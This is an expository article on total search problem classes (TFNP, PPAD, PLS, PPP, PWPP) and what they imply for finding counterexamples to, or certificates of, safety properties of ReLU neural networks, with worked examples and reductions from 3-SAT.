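# Verifying neural network safety as a search problem: TFNP, PPAD and the limits of checkable witnesses

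## Search problems that always have an answer

In computational complexity theory, a search problem is the task of finding an object that meets a stated condition, such as the prime factors of a number, a timetable without clashes, or an input on which a program fails. Some search problems provably have a solution for every instance, and anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one can take longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theorists call the class of these problems TFNP and sort them by the kind of theorem that proves a solution exists.

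Claims about the safety of neural networks lead to search problems too. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which engineers set by training on data. Suppose someone claims that a network never gives a dangerous output on a certain range of inputs. A counterexample, which is an input in that range with a dangerous output, refutes the claim. A certificate supports the claim by letting a checker conclude that no counterexample exists. Whether a counterexample or certificate exists, how long it is and how hard it is to find depend on the exact claim, and the theory of search problems has precise terms for each.

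### Instances, solutions and witnesses

A search problem is a relation R, the set of all pairs (I, s) where s is a solution to the instance I. Both I and s are strings of bits. The task is to take an instance I and output any s that solves it, or "no" if none exists. In factoring, for example, the instance 91 is paired with the solution 7 × 13.

*Structural Results for Total Search Complexity Classes* (Hollender, 2021) sets two conditions for the class FNP. The length of a solution s must be at most some fixed polynomial in the length of the instance I, and an algorithm must be able to decide in polynomial time whether (I, s) belongs to the relation R. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³, and it is the field's working definition of "efficient". A witness is a string that meets both conditions and settles an instance.

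The more familiar classes P, NP and coNP concern yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers. NP contains those whose "yes" instances have short, quickly checkable witnesses. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The witness is an assignment that does. In coNP, the "no" instances have such witnesses. "This formula is false under every assignment" is a coNP statement, because one satisfying assignment refutes it. Nobody knows a way to give a short proof whenever such a statement is true. Any claim that a property holds on every allowed input has the same form.

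FP is the class of search problems in FNP that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and P = NP holds exactly when FP = FNP. TFNP, which lies between FP and FNP, consists of the problems in FNP for which every instance has at least one solution. Deciding whether a solution exists is therefore trivial, and the difficulty lies entirely in finding one.

Theorists compare search problems using reductions. A reduction from R to S is a pair of polynomial-time functions f and g. The function f turns an instance I of R into an instance f(I) of S, and g turns any solution of f(I) back into a solution of I. A fast algorithm for S then gives a fast algorithm for R, which applies f, solves f(I) and applies g. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. SAT is complete for NP in this sense. No TFNP problem can be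 NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which few theorists expect, so total problems need their own theory of hardness.

### Total problems and promise problems

Factoring is unconditionally total because every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. Finding a satisfying assignment for a satisfiable 3-SAT formula (a list of clauses with three literals each) also has a solution for every permitted instance, but recognising which formulas are satisfiable is itself NP-complete. This is a promise problem, meaning that an algorithm for it has to work only on satisfiable formulas and may output anything on the rest.

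Hollender points out that the 3-SAT promise problem is as hard as anything in FNP, while no total problem can be that hard unless NP = coNP. So a promise that a solution exists does not make a problem more tractable than SAT. For a problem to be total, a solution must exist for every input string, with no condition that the solver has to take on trust.

Some promise problems can be made total, so that every instance has an answer. If a fast test recognises the permitted instances, the problem can accept a dummy answer for all the others. If no fast test is known, theorists often add "violation solutions", which are witnesses that the promise fails. The usual example involves Lipschitz continuity, the condition that a function's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, know of no easy way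 to check this condition for a function given as an arithmetic circuit, so they also accept as a solution two points between which the function changes too fast. The total version may be strictly harder than the promise version, because a solver must also handle instances that break the promise. A hardness proof for the total version might therefore not apply to functions that are Lipschitz. Fearnley and colleagues address this by using reductions that never create a violation where the original instance had none.

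### Five classes and the arguments behind them

TFNP probably has no complete problem. In *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Roughgarden (2017) explains that NP has a generic complete problem because every problem in NP belongs there for the same reason: a polynomial-time machine can check its solutions. Problems belong to TFNP for different reasons. For example, number theory guarantees that every number has a factorisation, and topology guarantees that every game has a Nash equilibrium. Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument*, therefore divided TFNP according to the argument that proves a solution exists. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) had already introduced one of the resulting classes in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, a similar study of local optima.

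Each class has a canonical problem and consists of every TFNP problem that reduces to it. For the discrete classes, an instance of the canonical problem is one or two Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit with n input bits describes an object with 2ⁿ parts, but the circuit itself may be small.

The canonical problem for **PPAD** is End-of-Line, which is about finding the ends of paths in a directed graph. A successor circuit S and a predecessor circuit P define the graph on the vertices 1 to 2ⁿ. An edge runs from v to w when S(v) = w and P(w) = v, so every vertex has at most one edge in and one edge out. Vertex 1 is a source, with an edge out and none in. A solution is any other end of a path, either a sink (an edge in, none out) or another source.

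In a graph with eight vertices, one path runs 1→4→6→3, another runs 7→2→8, and vertex 5 is isolated. The solutions are 3, 7 and 8. At least one solution must exist because the graph is finite and the walk from vertex 1 can never revisit a vertex, so it has to stop. Revisiting a vertex would require a second edge into it, or an edge into vertex 1, and neither is allowed. A solver does not have to report where that walk stops, so 7 is as valid an answer as 3.

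Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous function f from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has a point x with f(x) = x. Finding an approximate fixed point is PPAD-complete.

**PLS** (polynomial local search) is based on the fact that a quantity with finitely many possible values cannot fall forever. In the canonical problem, Localopt, a circuit V gives each node a value and a circuit S gives each node a candidate for improvement. A solution is a node v with V(S(v)) ≥ V(v), meaning that its candidate does not have a lower value. Suppose four nodes have values 4, 2, 3 and 1, and S sends node 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to itself. A search from node 1 moves to node 2 and stops there, because node 3 has a higher value. Node 2 is a correct answer even though node 4 has the lowest value. Any local optimum solves a PLS problem, but finding the best one is often NP-hard.

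Such a potential is not always obvious. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (Yannakakis, 2008) uses an early neural network model in which each node is in state +1 or −1 and undirected weighted links join the nodes. A node is stable when its state agrees with the sign of the weighted sum of its neighbours' states plus a threshold, which can be zero. Every such network has a configuration in which all nodes are stable. To define the potential, multiply each link's weight by the states of its two nodes, add up the results, and then add each node's threshold times its state. Flipping an unstable node always raises this total, so repeated flipping must end in a stable configuration. For example, suppose three nodes with zero thresholds are all linked to each other with weight −1 and all start at +1. Each node has a weighted sum of −2 and is unstable. Flipping one node to −1 raises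 the total from −3 to 1 and makes all three stable, since the other two now have sums of 0, which agree with either state. Finding a stable configuration is PLS-complete.

**CLS**, for continuous local search, replaces the nodes with points of a cube. Its canonical problem has a function p that assigns each point a value, a function g that assigns each point a next point, a Lipschitz bound L for both, and a tolerance ε. A solution is a point x with p(g(x)) ≥ p(x) − ε, where the next step lowers the value by at most ε. The definition uses three dimensions, but the idea is the same in one. On the interval from 0 to 1, let p(x) = x, g(x) = x/2 and ε = 0.05. A step from x lowers the value by x/2, so the solutions are the points up to 0.1. A solution always exists because p cannot keep falling by more than ε forever. This also follows from Brouwer's theorem, which gives g a fixed point, where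 the value does not change. CLS equals the intersection of PPAD and PLS. A CLS solver could therefore take the eight-vertex graph and the four-node search above as a pair and return a solution to one of them, with no guarantee of which.

**PPP** is based on the pigeonhole principle. Sotiraki, Zampetakis and Zirdelis (2018), in *PPP-Completeness with Connections to Cryptography*, state its canonical problem, Pigeonhole Circuit, for a circuit C with n input bits and n output bits. A solution is either an input that C maps to the all-zero string or a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. If no input maps to the all-zero string, the 2ⁿ inputs share at most 2ⁿ − 1 outputs, so at least two inputs must collide. For example, with n = 2, let C send 00 to 10, 01 to 11, 10 to 01 and 11 to 11. No input maps to 00, and the inputs 01 and 11 collide. If C instead sends 11 to 00,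 there is no collision, but 11 is a solution because it maps to the all-zero string.

PPP contains PPAD, as the eight-vertex graph illustrates. The reduction maps each vertex to its successor, and each sink or lone vertex to itself. Vertex 1 represents zero, and nothing maps to it, so the only solutions are collisions. These occur exactly at the sinks. Vertices 6 and 3 both map to 3, and vertices 2 and 8 both map to 8.

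**PWPP** uses the weak pigeonhole principle, in which the circuit has fewer output bits than input bits. The version in *The PPP-completeness of the Ward-Szabo theorem* (2025) has n input bits and n − 1 output bits, and only a collision counts as a solution. For example, a circuit could take three bits a, b and c and output two bits, one for whether a differs from b and one for whether b differs from c. The eight inputs share four outputs, and each input collides with its complement, such as 000 with 111. PWPP lies inside PPP because appending a constant 1 bit to the output ensures that no input maps to the all-zero string, which leaves collisions as the only solutions.

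*PPP-Completeness and Extremal Combinatorics* (2022) notes that collisions are easy to find when a function shrinks its input to an extreme degree. A circuit with 1,000 input bits and 10 output bits has only 1,024 possible outputs, so evaluating it on 1,025 different inputs is certain to produce a collision. Finding one becomes difficult when the number of possible outputs is exponential.

### Why existence does not give a method

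Each existence argument above also gives an algorithm, which follows the path, keeps improving the solution, or lists outputs until two agree. But these algorithms can take too many steps to be practical. An End-of-Line instance with n = 100 has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ vertices, and a computer that followed a billion edges a second could need about 40 trillion years to reach the end of one path.

A problem can be easy even if one algorithm for it is slow. Yannakakis describes networks with states +1 and −1 in which flipping takes exponentially many steps from most starting configurations, whichever unstable node flips at each step. He also discusses linear programming, where the simplex method, a local search that moves from corner to corner, takes exponentially long under many of its rules. Other methods that don't move this way solve linear programs in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a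 shortcut for PPAD, PLS or PPP. Nobody can prove that there is none, either, because the proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The evidence for hardness is weaker than a proof and comes in two kinds.

Some lower bounds treat the function as a black box, which a solver may query but not inspect. These bounds can be proved without unproven assumptions, and the proof for the pigeonhole problem is short. Let the function be a random one-to-one mapping of the n-bit strings to themselves. It has no collisions, so the only solution is the single input that maps to zero, and q queries find it with probability q/2ⁿ. Roughgarden also reports exponential black-box lower bounds for End-of-Line and Brouwer fixed points. Black-box arguments also separate the classes from each other, which is why theorists believe that PPAD, PLS and PPP are distinct. *Black-Box PWPP Is Not Turing-Closed* (2026) shows that,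 in the black-box setting, PWPP is smaller than the class of problems a solver can handle by asking for several collisions in turn, with each request depending on earlier answers.

Black-box bounds rule out only methods that probe the circuit without reading it. A real instance includes the circuit, so a solver can read it, and the bounds don't apply to methods that exploit its structure.

The other evidence comes from cryptography, and it applies even to solvers that read the circuit. A one-way permutation π scrambles its inputs in a way that is easy to compute but hard to invert. To invert it at a target y, build a circuit that computes π(x) and flips each bit where y has a 1. This circuit has no collisions, and the only input it maps to zero is the x with π(x) = y. A fast algorithm for PPP would therefore break every one-way permutation. Similarly, a fast algorithm for PWPP would break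 all collision-resistant hash functions, the shrinking functions used in computer security to fingerprint files.

*Quantum Advantage from One-Way Functions* (2023) proves an equivalence for PWPP, though with a weaker kind of hash function. "Auxiliary-input" collision-resistant hash functions exist exactly when PWPP has problems that no efficient randomised algorithm solves. "Auxiliary-input" means that for every efficient attacker, there are infinitely many functions in the family on which the attack fails. These functions may differ between attackers, and there need not be a known way to find them. This guarantee is weaker than cryptographers would want, but it roughly describes worst-case hardness.

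Proofs that PPAD and PLS are hard have needed stronger assumptions. Hollender reports that Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen based the hardness of PPAD on injective one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method of scrambling programs, and that Hubáček and Yogev extended the result to CLS. Jawale and colleagues later showed that CLS is hard if Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations, takes close to exponential time to solve. Since CLS lies inside both PPAD and PLS, its hardness implies that both are hard. When Hollender wrote, it was still unknown whether PPAD is hard if one-way functions exist, which is the minimal assumption of cryptography.

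Hubáček, Naor and Yogev showed that if NP has problems that are hard on average, so does TFNP, and Roughgarden sketches the proof. It starts with an NP problem whose random instances are hard, so about half of them have witnesses (otherwise guessing would do well). It then fixes 2n bit patterns and uses them to turn a random n-bit seed into 2n instances. If the patterns are chosen at random, the chance that all 2n instances from a given seed lack a witness is about 2⁻²ⁿ. There are only 2ⁿ seeds, so almost every choice of patterns gives every seed at least one instance with a witness. The new task, finding a witness for any one of the 2n instances, therefore always has a solution. A solver cannot tell which of the 2n instances was the original, so it solves that one with probability at least 1/(2n), which is enough to contradict average-case hardness. Choosing the patterns efficiently requires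 a further assumption. No analogous result was known for PPAD.

These results concern the hardest instances of each class, or specially built distributions, so a problem's membership in one of these classes does not prove that instances from practice are hard. Particular families can be easier. *Subexponential Algorithms for Total Search Problems in the Dense Pigeonhole Regime* (2026) gives faster algorithms for several natural pigeonhole problems, including a restricted range of a lattice problem whose general form is PWPP-complete.

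### Networks and safety properties

A ReLU network alternates between two steps. An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. The function ReLU(t) = max(0, t) then replaces each negative coordinate with zero. The weights here are rational, so the network can be written as a finite string and serve as an instance of a search problem.

These networks are closely related to what Hollender calls linear arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract, multiply by a constant, and take the maximum or minimum of two numbers. Every ReLU network is such a circuit. Conversely, ReLU networks can compute the maximum and minimum gates, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Two of Hollender's lemmas therefore apply to ReLU networks. Evaluating a network on a rational input takes polynomial time, and every network is Lipschitz, with a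 constant that may be very large but has a description of polynomial length. Because of the second lemma, total problems about ReLU networks need no violation solutions for Lipschitz continuity.

A safety property consists of an input region, defined by linear inequalities, and a linear condition on the output. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.01 from those in a particular image of a stop sign, and the condition might be that the score for "stop sign" exceeds the score for "speed limit". The verification problem is to decide whether every input in the region meets the condition.

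A network with two inputs and a single ReLU is enough to see the parts at work:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Suppose the region is the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the claim is that the output is at most 0.8. The input (1, 1) is a counterexample, because f(1, 1) = 1. Checking this takes a few comparisons and one run of the network. The counterexamples fill the corner where x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.8, a triangle that covers 2% of the square. A test of 100 random inputs would miss this triangle about 13% of the time.

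With more inputs, random testing becomes very unlikely to find a violation. For ten inputs and the function ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9), the same claim fails on a fraction of the cube equal to 0.2¹⁰/10!, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Yet anyone who reads the weights can see that the output is largest when every input is 1. The black-box lower bounds are limited for the same reason, since they apply only to algorithms that probe the function without reading its circuit.

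If we weaken the claim on the unit square to "output at most 1", it becomes true, and adding the inequalities x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 proves it. The search for a counterexample now has no solution, so it is not a total search problem, but the two inequalities are a witness that the claim holds. A network with millions of ReLUs may have no witness this short. For any safety question, we therefore need to know whether the search it poses has a solution on every instance, and whether a solution is short and simple enough to check.

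## Finding a counterexample to a safety claim

Verification researchers usually study the counterexample search as the yes-or-no question of whether an allowed input can reach a forbidden output, so they call it reachability.

### How long a counterexample has to be

Counterexamples are easy to check, so the search belongs to FNP if they are also short. It is less obvious that they are short, because inputs are real numbers and a network might fail only on inputs with too many digits to write down. For instance, if a unit could square its input, the only counterexample might be √2, which cannot be written as a fraction.

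In the 2017 paper that introduced the verification program Reluplex, Katz and colleagues claimed that reachability is NP-complete. Their proof of membership in NP is incomplete because it guesses an input and runs the network on it without limiting the length of the guess. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange doubted the proof but not the result, and repaired the proof by guessing which ReLUs are active instead.

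A ReLU takes an input t and outputs y. An active unit has t ≥ 0 and y = t, while an inactive one has t ≤ 0 and y = 0. These conditions are linear, so once we guess the state of every unit, using one bit per ReLU, the whole network becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. To look for a counterexample to the claim that the output is at most τ, we add the inequalities that define the input region and maximise the output. This is a linear program, which we can solve in polynomial time, and a maximum above τ gives a counterexample.

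The guess also limits how long the input needs to be. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, because some optimum lies at a corner of the feasible region, where several inequalities hold with equality. Solving those equations gives fractions of moderate size. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses this fact to establish the bound that Katz and colleagues lacked. If a network has a counterexample, it has a rational one of polynomial length, so the search is in FNP.

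The earlier example, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the claim "output at most 0.8" on the unit square, has one ReLU and therefore two cases. If the unit is inactive, the output is 0, which satisfies the claim. If it is active, the linear program maximises x₁ + x₂ − 1 subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and both inputs lying between 0 and 1. The maximum is 1, attained at (1, 1), so that input is a counterexample. The weaker claim "output at most 1" holds because the maxima in the two cases are 0 and 1.

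This procedure needs two programs for one ReLU and up to 2ᵏ for k of them, so 300 ReLUs could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs. As Sälzer and Lange note, reachability takes only polynomial time if we fix the number of ReLUs in advance, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, not the continuum of possible inputs.

Practical verifiers try to avoid listing every case, for example by using an integer-programming solver to choose which units are active. Sälzer and Lange describe the translation, which writes t = y − s with y and s both at least 0, and adds a switch z that is either 0 or 1. The inequalities y ≤ M(1 − z) and s ≤ M′z force s = 0 when z = 0 and y = 0 when z = 1. M and M′ must be large enough to cover every value t can take, so the input region must generally be bounded. In the two-input example, t runs from −1 to 1, so both constants can be 1. A good solver discards many combinations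 of switches at once, but no known method is efficient for every network.

### A network that counts true clauses

A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the search is NP-hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a compact version of this reduction. It starts from a formula with n variables and m clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, and the formula is true when all its clauses are true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and its output is the number of true clauses.

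For a variable a with input z, the network computes a value for each of the two literals:

α(a) = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

α(¬a) = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

The value of a stays at 0 until z reaches ½, then rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there. The value of ¬a is 1 up to z = 0, then falls to 0 at z = ½ and stays there. For each clause, the network adds the three literal values to get a sum s and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps s at 1. An output unit adds up these capped sums. The network uses four units per variable, two per clause and one for the output, or 4n + 2m + 1 in total.

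When every input is 0 or 1, the output is exactly the number of true clauses. But a solver may also try fractional inputs, and the reduction would fail if one of them scored higher than every 0/1 input. Wurm rules this out by rounding each coordinate of an input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If a clause containing a is false under the rounded assignment, a's input is at most ½, so α(a) = 0. If a false clause contains ¬a, a's input is above ½, so α(¬a) = 0. All three literal values in a false clause are therefore 0, and the clause adds nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1, so the output never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded assignment makes true.

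The safety claim is that this network outputs at most m − 1 whenever every input lies between 0 and 1. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample because it gives an output of m. Conversely, every counterexample rounds to an assignment that satisfies more than m − 1 clauses, and therefore all m. Rounding thus provides the map from counterexamples back to satisfying assignments that a reduction between search problems requires.

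The two-clause formula (a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", gives a network with 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 units. The safety claim is that the network's output is at most 1.

| Input (a, b, c) | First clause | Second clause | Output | Rounded assignment | True clauses after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
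| (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |

The third input violates the claim even though none of its coordinates is 0 or 1, and rounding its coordinates gives a satisfying assignment. The last input shows that setting every variable to an intermediate value does not help violate the claim.

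Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude fractional inputs with a filter, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1). They believed that, for x between 0 and 1, its value stays between 0 and ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that every x between 0 and 1 passes for any ε up to ½. For example, with ε = 0.1, the input x = 0.5 gives 0. They replaced the filter with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Wurm's network needs no filter because fractional inputs can stay in the search without harm.

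Reachability is therefore NP-complete, and the verification problem, which has the opposite answer on every instance, is coNP-complete.

### How simple the network can be

A reduction may produce networks that look nothing like those in use, so it matters how much of the construction the proof needs. Sälzer and Lange need only one hidden layer and one output. For each input x, their network adds ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance from x to ½. When x is between 0 and 1, this distance is at most ½, and it equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. For each clause, the network subtracts the penalty ReLU(1 − s), where s is now the sum of x for each plain variable and 1 − x for each negated one. The output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

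For the two-clause formula, this network has eight ReLUs, and the safety claim is that the output stays below 1.5. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 1.5, so it is a counterexample. The input (1, 1, 0) makes the second clause false and gives 0.5. The fractional input (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) avoids both penalties but gives only 0.7 because its coordinates are too close to ½.

Sälzer and Lange prove that exact verification remains NP-hard even when a network's weights and biases take only three values, −c, 0 and d, for any positive rational numbers c and d. Another of their hardness proofs uses networks in which no unit has more than two inputs with non-zero weight. They conclude that useful classes of networks that can be verified quickly and exactly are unlikely to be easy to find.

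All these networks have at least one input per variable, so verification might still be easy for networks with few inputs and narrow layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, study networks with a single input between 0 and 1, a fixed width (the number of units in each hidden layer) and any number of layers. At width 1, verification takes polynomial time. The network passes one number from layer to layer, and each ReLU adds at most one bend to a function that never switches between rising and falling, so a verifier can list all the function's linear pieces. At width 4, finding an input that meets a given output condition is already NP-complete.

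The width-4 proof has to encode an entire truth assignment as one real number. Bournez and colleagues use base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so the assignment (true, false, false) becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. Codes that begin with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and codes that begin with 3 lie between ¾ and 1, so the network's output can change gradually from one digit to the other in the gap between them. Binary digits would not work because the first one jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce that jump.

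Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not codes for any assignment, so the network repeats a small block of width 2 once per variable to compute an error that is 0 only very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes. The network carries this error to the end and combines it with the clause count. If the input has to be a valid code, the problem is NP-complete at width 3, and only width 2 remains open. For arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1, widths 2 and 3 are both open.

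Limiting a network's width does not limit its number of ReLUs. A network of width 4 can have thousands of layers, and the construction adds layers as the formula grows.

### Whether noise on the weights helps

Each of these networks has carefully chosen weights, and training doesn't produce such exact patterns, so perhaps the hard instances depend on coincidences that a little random noise would destroy. Smoothed analysis is a way to test this idea. An adversary picks an instance, independent noise changes every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Theorists have used this approach to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

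Adding random noise to a network's parameters does not make exact verification easy, unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of yes-or-no questions that fast randomised algorithms answer with a small chance of error. Few theorists expect that containment. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that it would follow if an always-correct verifier had polynomial expected running time after the noise for every original network. The paper adds Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, clips the results to the range from −2 to 2, and rounds them so that the network remains a finite string. The result holds for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, on networks with one hidden layer and coefficients between −1 and 1.

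Wurm's network would not be enough for this proof because its maximum output differs by as little as 1 between a satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one, however long the formula is, and small errors in thousands of weights can add up to more than that. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. He builds a network with four ReLUs per clause in which each true clause adds exactly ⅓ to the output. For m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

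The margin and the effect of the noise now both grow with the number of clauses, m, but the margin is larger. By Soltanalian's bounds, noise of this size shifts the output by at most about 0.009m on average, while the margin is about 0.017m. The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% because the construction has at least 64 clauses. A randomised algorithm for SAT could therefore build the network, add the noise, run the fast verifier and report its answer.

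The theorem concerns the worst network an adversary can choose before noise is added, and Soltanalian says explicitly that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. With the paper's constants, the proof works only for noise with a standard deviation up to about 0.0009, so it does not establish what happens with larger noise. The theorem does rule out exact coincidences among the weights as the only reason verification is hard.

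### Why the search does not reduce to a total problem

Every problem in FNP, including every problem in TFNP, reduces to the counterexample search. A program that always found counterexamples quickly could therefore be used to find Brouwer fixed points and hash collisions quickly. A reduction from the counterexample search to End-of-Line would show that finding counterexamples is no harder than finding a second endpoint in a directed graph made of paths and cycles.

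Megiddo and Papadimitriou proved in 1991 that such a reduction is impossible unless NP = coNP. Roughgarden presents their argument for SAT and Nash equilibria in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). The version for networks below is a short derivation from their argument, not a separately published theorem.

Suppose that functions f and g reduce the counterexample search to some TFNP problem S. An instance I of the search consists of a network, a region and a condition. The function f maps I to an instance f(I) of S, and g turns every solution of f(I) into a counterexample, or into "no" if I has none.

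Now let I be safe. Since S is total, f(I) still has a solution s, and since S is in FNP, s is short and quick to check. Because g is correct on every solution, g(s) is "no". This makes s a certificate of safety. A checker computes f(I), confirms that s solves it, and confirms that g(s) is "no". An unsafe network can never pass these checks, because g would turn every solution of f(I) into a counterexample.

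Every safe network would then have a short certificate, so the verification problem would be in NP. But that problem is coNP-complete, because the claim about Wurm's network is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short proof of unsatisfiability, and NP would equal coNP.

A small example shows how surprising this would be. Three variables can form eight clauses that each contain all three variables and differ only in which ones are negated. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the output of Wurm's network never exceeds 7 and the claim "output at most 7" is true. If S were End-of-Line, f would turn this network into a description of a graph, and the label of a single path end would prove the claim. We can check three variables by trying all eight assignments, but with a thousand variables the label would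 replace a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments.

The proof uses both defining properties of TFNP, that every instance has a solution and that solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Consider the problem of finding an input in a bounded region that maximizes the network's output. A maximizing input of polynomial length always exists, and finding one immediately settles the safety claim, so the problem is NP-hard. But checking that an input is a maximizer requires ruling out a larger output everywhere else in the region, which is as hard as verification itself. The problem is therefore not known to be in FNP, so the proof does not apply and the problem's NP-hardness does not imply that NP = coNP.

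The University of Oxford lecture slides *Search problems, and total search problems* (2022) also give the converse. If NP = coNP, every safe network has a short certificate, so the task "find a counterexample or a certificate" always has a solution. For particular networks, proof systems can sometimes supply such certificates whether or not NP = coNP.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument requires a reduction that works for all networks, so it does not apply to families that exclude the hard ones. A small restriction can be enough to exclude them. For example, if a network has one hidden layer and no hidden unit has a positive output weight, the output is a concave function. One linear program then finds its maximum on the region, so verification takes polynomial time.

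Making all the output weights positive has the opposite effect. Soltanalian describes a network that sums |xᵢ − xⱼ|, computed as ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), over the edges of a graph. Its maximum on the unit cube is the largest number of edges that can be cut by dividing the vertices into two groups. This number is NP-hard to compute. For a triangle, the maximum is 2, at inputs such as (1, 0, 0).

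The argument also does not address average cases. Searches could still be easy on the networks that training usually produces, or a reduction to a total problem could fail only on rare networks. Soltanalian notes that verification competitions show large differences in difficulty between benchmarks, but no theorem identifies the distribution that training produces. Hubáček, Naor and Yogev needed a further assumption to extend average-case hardness from NP to TFNP. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) assumes only a strong form of average-case hardness in NP and derives that either one-way functions exist or TFNP also contains a problem that is hard on average. This makes it less likely that average-case hardness is confined to searches that may have no solution, though it does not identify which networks are hard.

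The argument also holds when the network is promised to be unsafe. The promise excludes safe networks, but f is an ordinary algorithm, so we can still run it on one. S is total, so the resulting instance has a solution s. We no longer know what g will output, but the certificate requires only that the output not be a counterexample, and a safe network has none. A promise of failure alone therefore does not make the search reducible to a TFNP problem unless NP = coNP.

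The search for a counterexample becomes total if a fast test recognises the networks in a family and a theorem guarantees that each of them violates the safety claim, because every other network can be given a dummy answer. Brouwer's theorem provides one such family, the ReLU networks that have as many outputs as inputs and a final layer that keeps every output coordinate between 0 and 1. Each of these networks leaves at least one point of the unit cube in place, so the claim that it moves every point is always false. The search for such a point is in TFNP, although finding one may still be hard.

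## Short proofs that a network is safe

The search for a counterexample is not total because safe networks have none. One way to make it total is to accept a certificate of safety as an answer too. Given a network, an input region and an output condition, the task is then to return either a counterexample or a certificate.

### A counterexample or a certificate

A proof system for safety is a polynomial-time checker V that reads an instance I and a string π, and π is a certificate, or proof, for I if V accepts. V must be sound (it accepts only if I is safe) and complete (every safe I has some π that it accepts). A list of linear-programming results for every combination of active and inactive units could serve as a certificate, but it can be exponentially long. We therefore fix a polynomial p and allow only proofs of length at most p(|I|), where |I| is the length of the instance.

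Every unsafe network has a short counterexample, so the two-sided problem is total, with short answers, exactly when every safe network has a proof in V of length at most p(|I|). No proof system has proofs this short for all safe networks unless NP = coNP, but one may have them for a restricted family of networks.

For such a family, the verification problem is in NP ∩ coNP, because both answers have short witnesses. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* describes TFNP as the search version of this class, F(NP ∩ coNP). Every question in NP ∩ coNP gives a total search problem, in which the task is to find a witness for whichever answer is correct. Conversely, every TFNP problem arises this way from a question whose answer is always "yes".

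A counterexample and a proof of safety can both be short and still hard to find, as a family of networks based on factoring shows. For whole numbers N and k, a 3-SAT formula can express that N = a × b for some a between 2 and k. Wurm's construction turns this formula into a network that counts true clauses. If the formula has m clauses, the claim "output at most m − 1" is false exactly when N has a factor between 2 and k. For N = 91 and k = 10, every counterexample rounds to an assignment that encodes the factor 7. For k = 6, the claim is true, and the factorisation 7 × 13 is a certificate. The checker multiplies the factors, confirms that both are primes above 6, and rebuilds the network from N and k to confirm that it matches the one being verified.

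All these steps take polynomial time, so the two-sided problem for this family is in TFNP. But a fast solver for it would factor numbers quickly, since with k = N − 1 it returns a factor of any composite N. Nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers on an ordinary computer.

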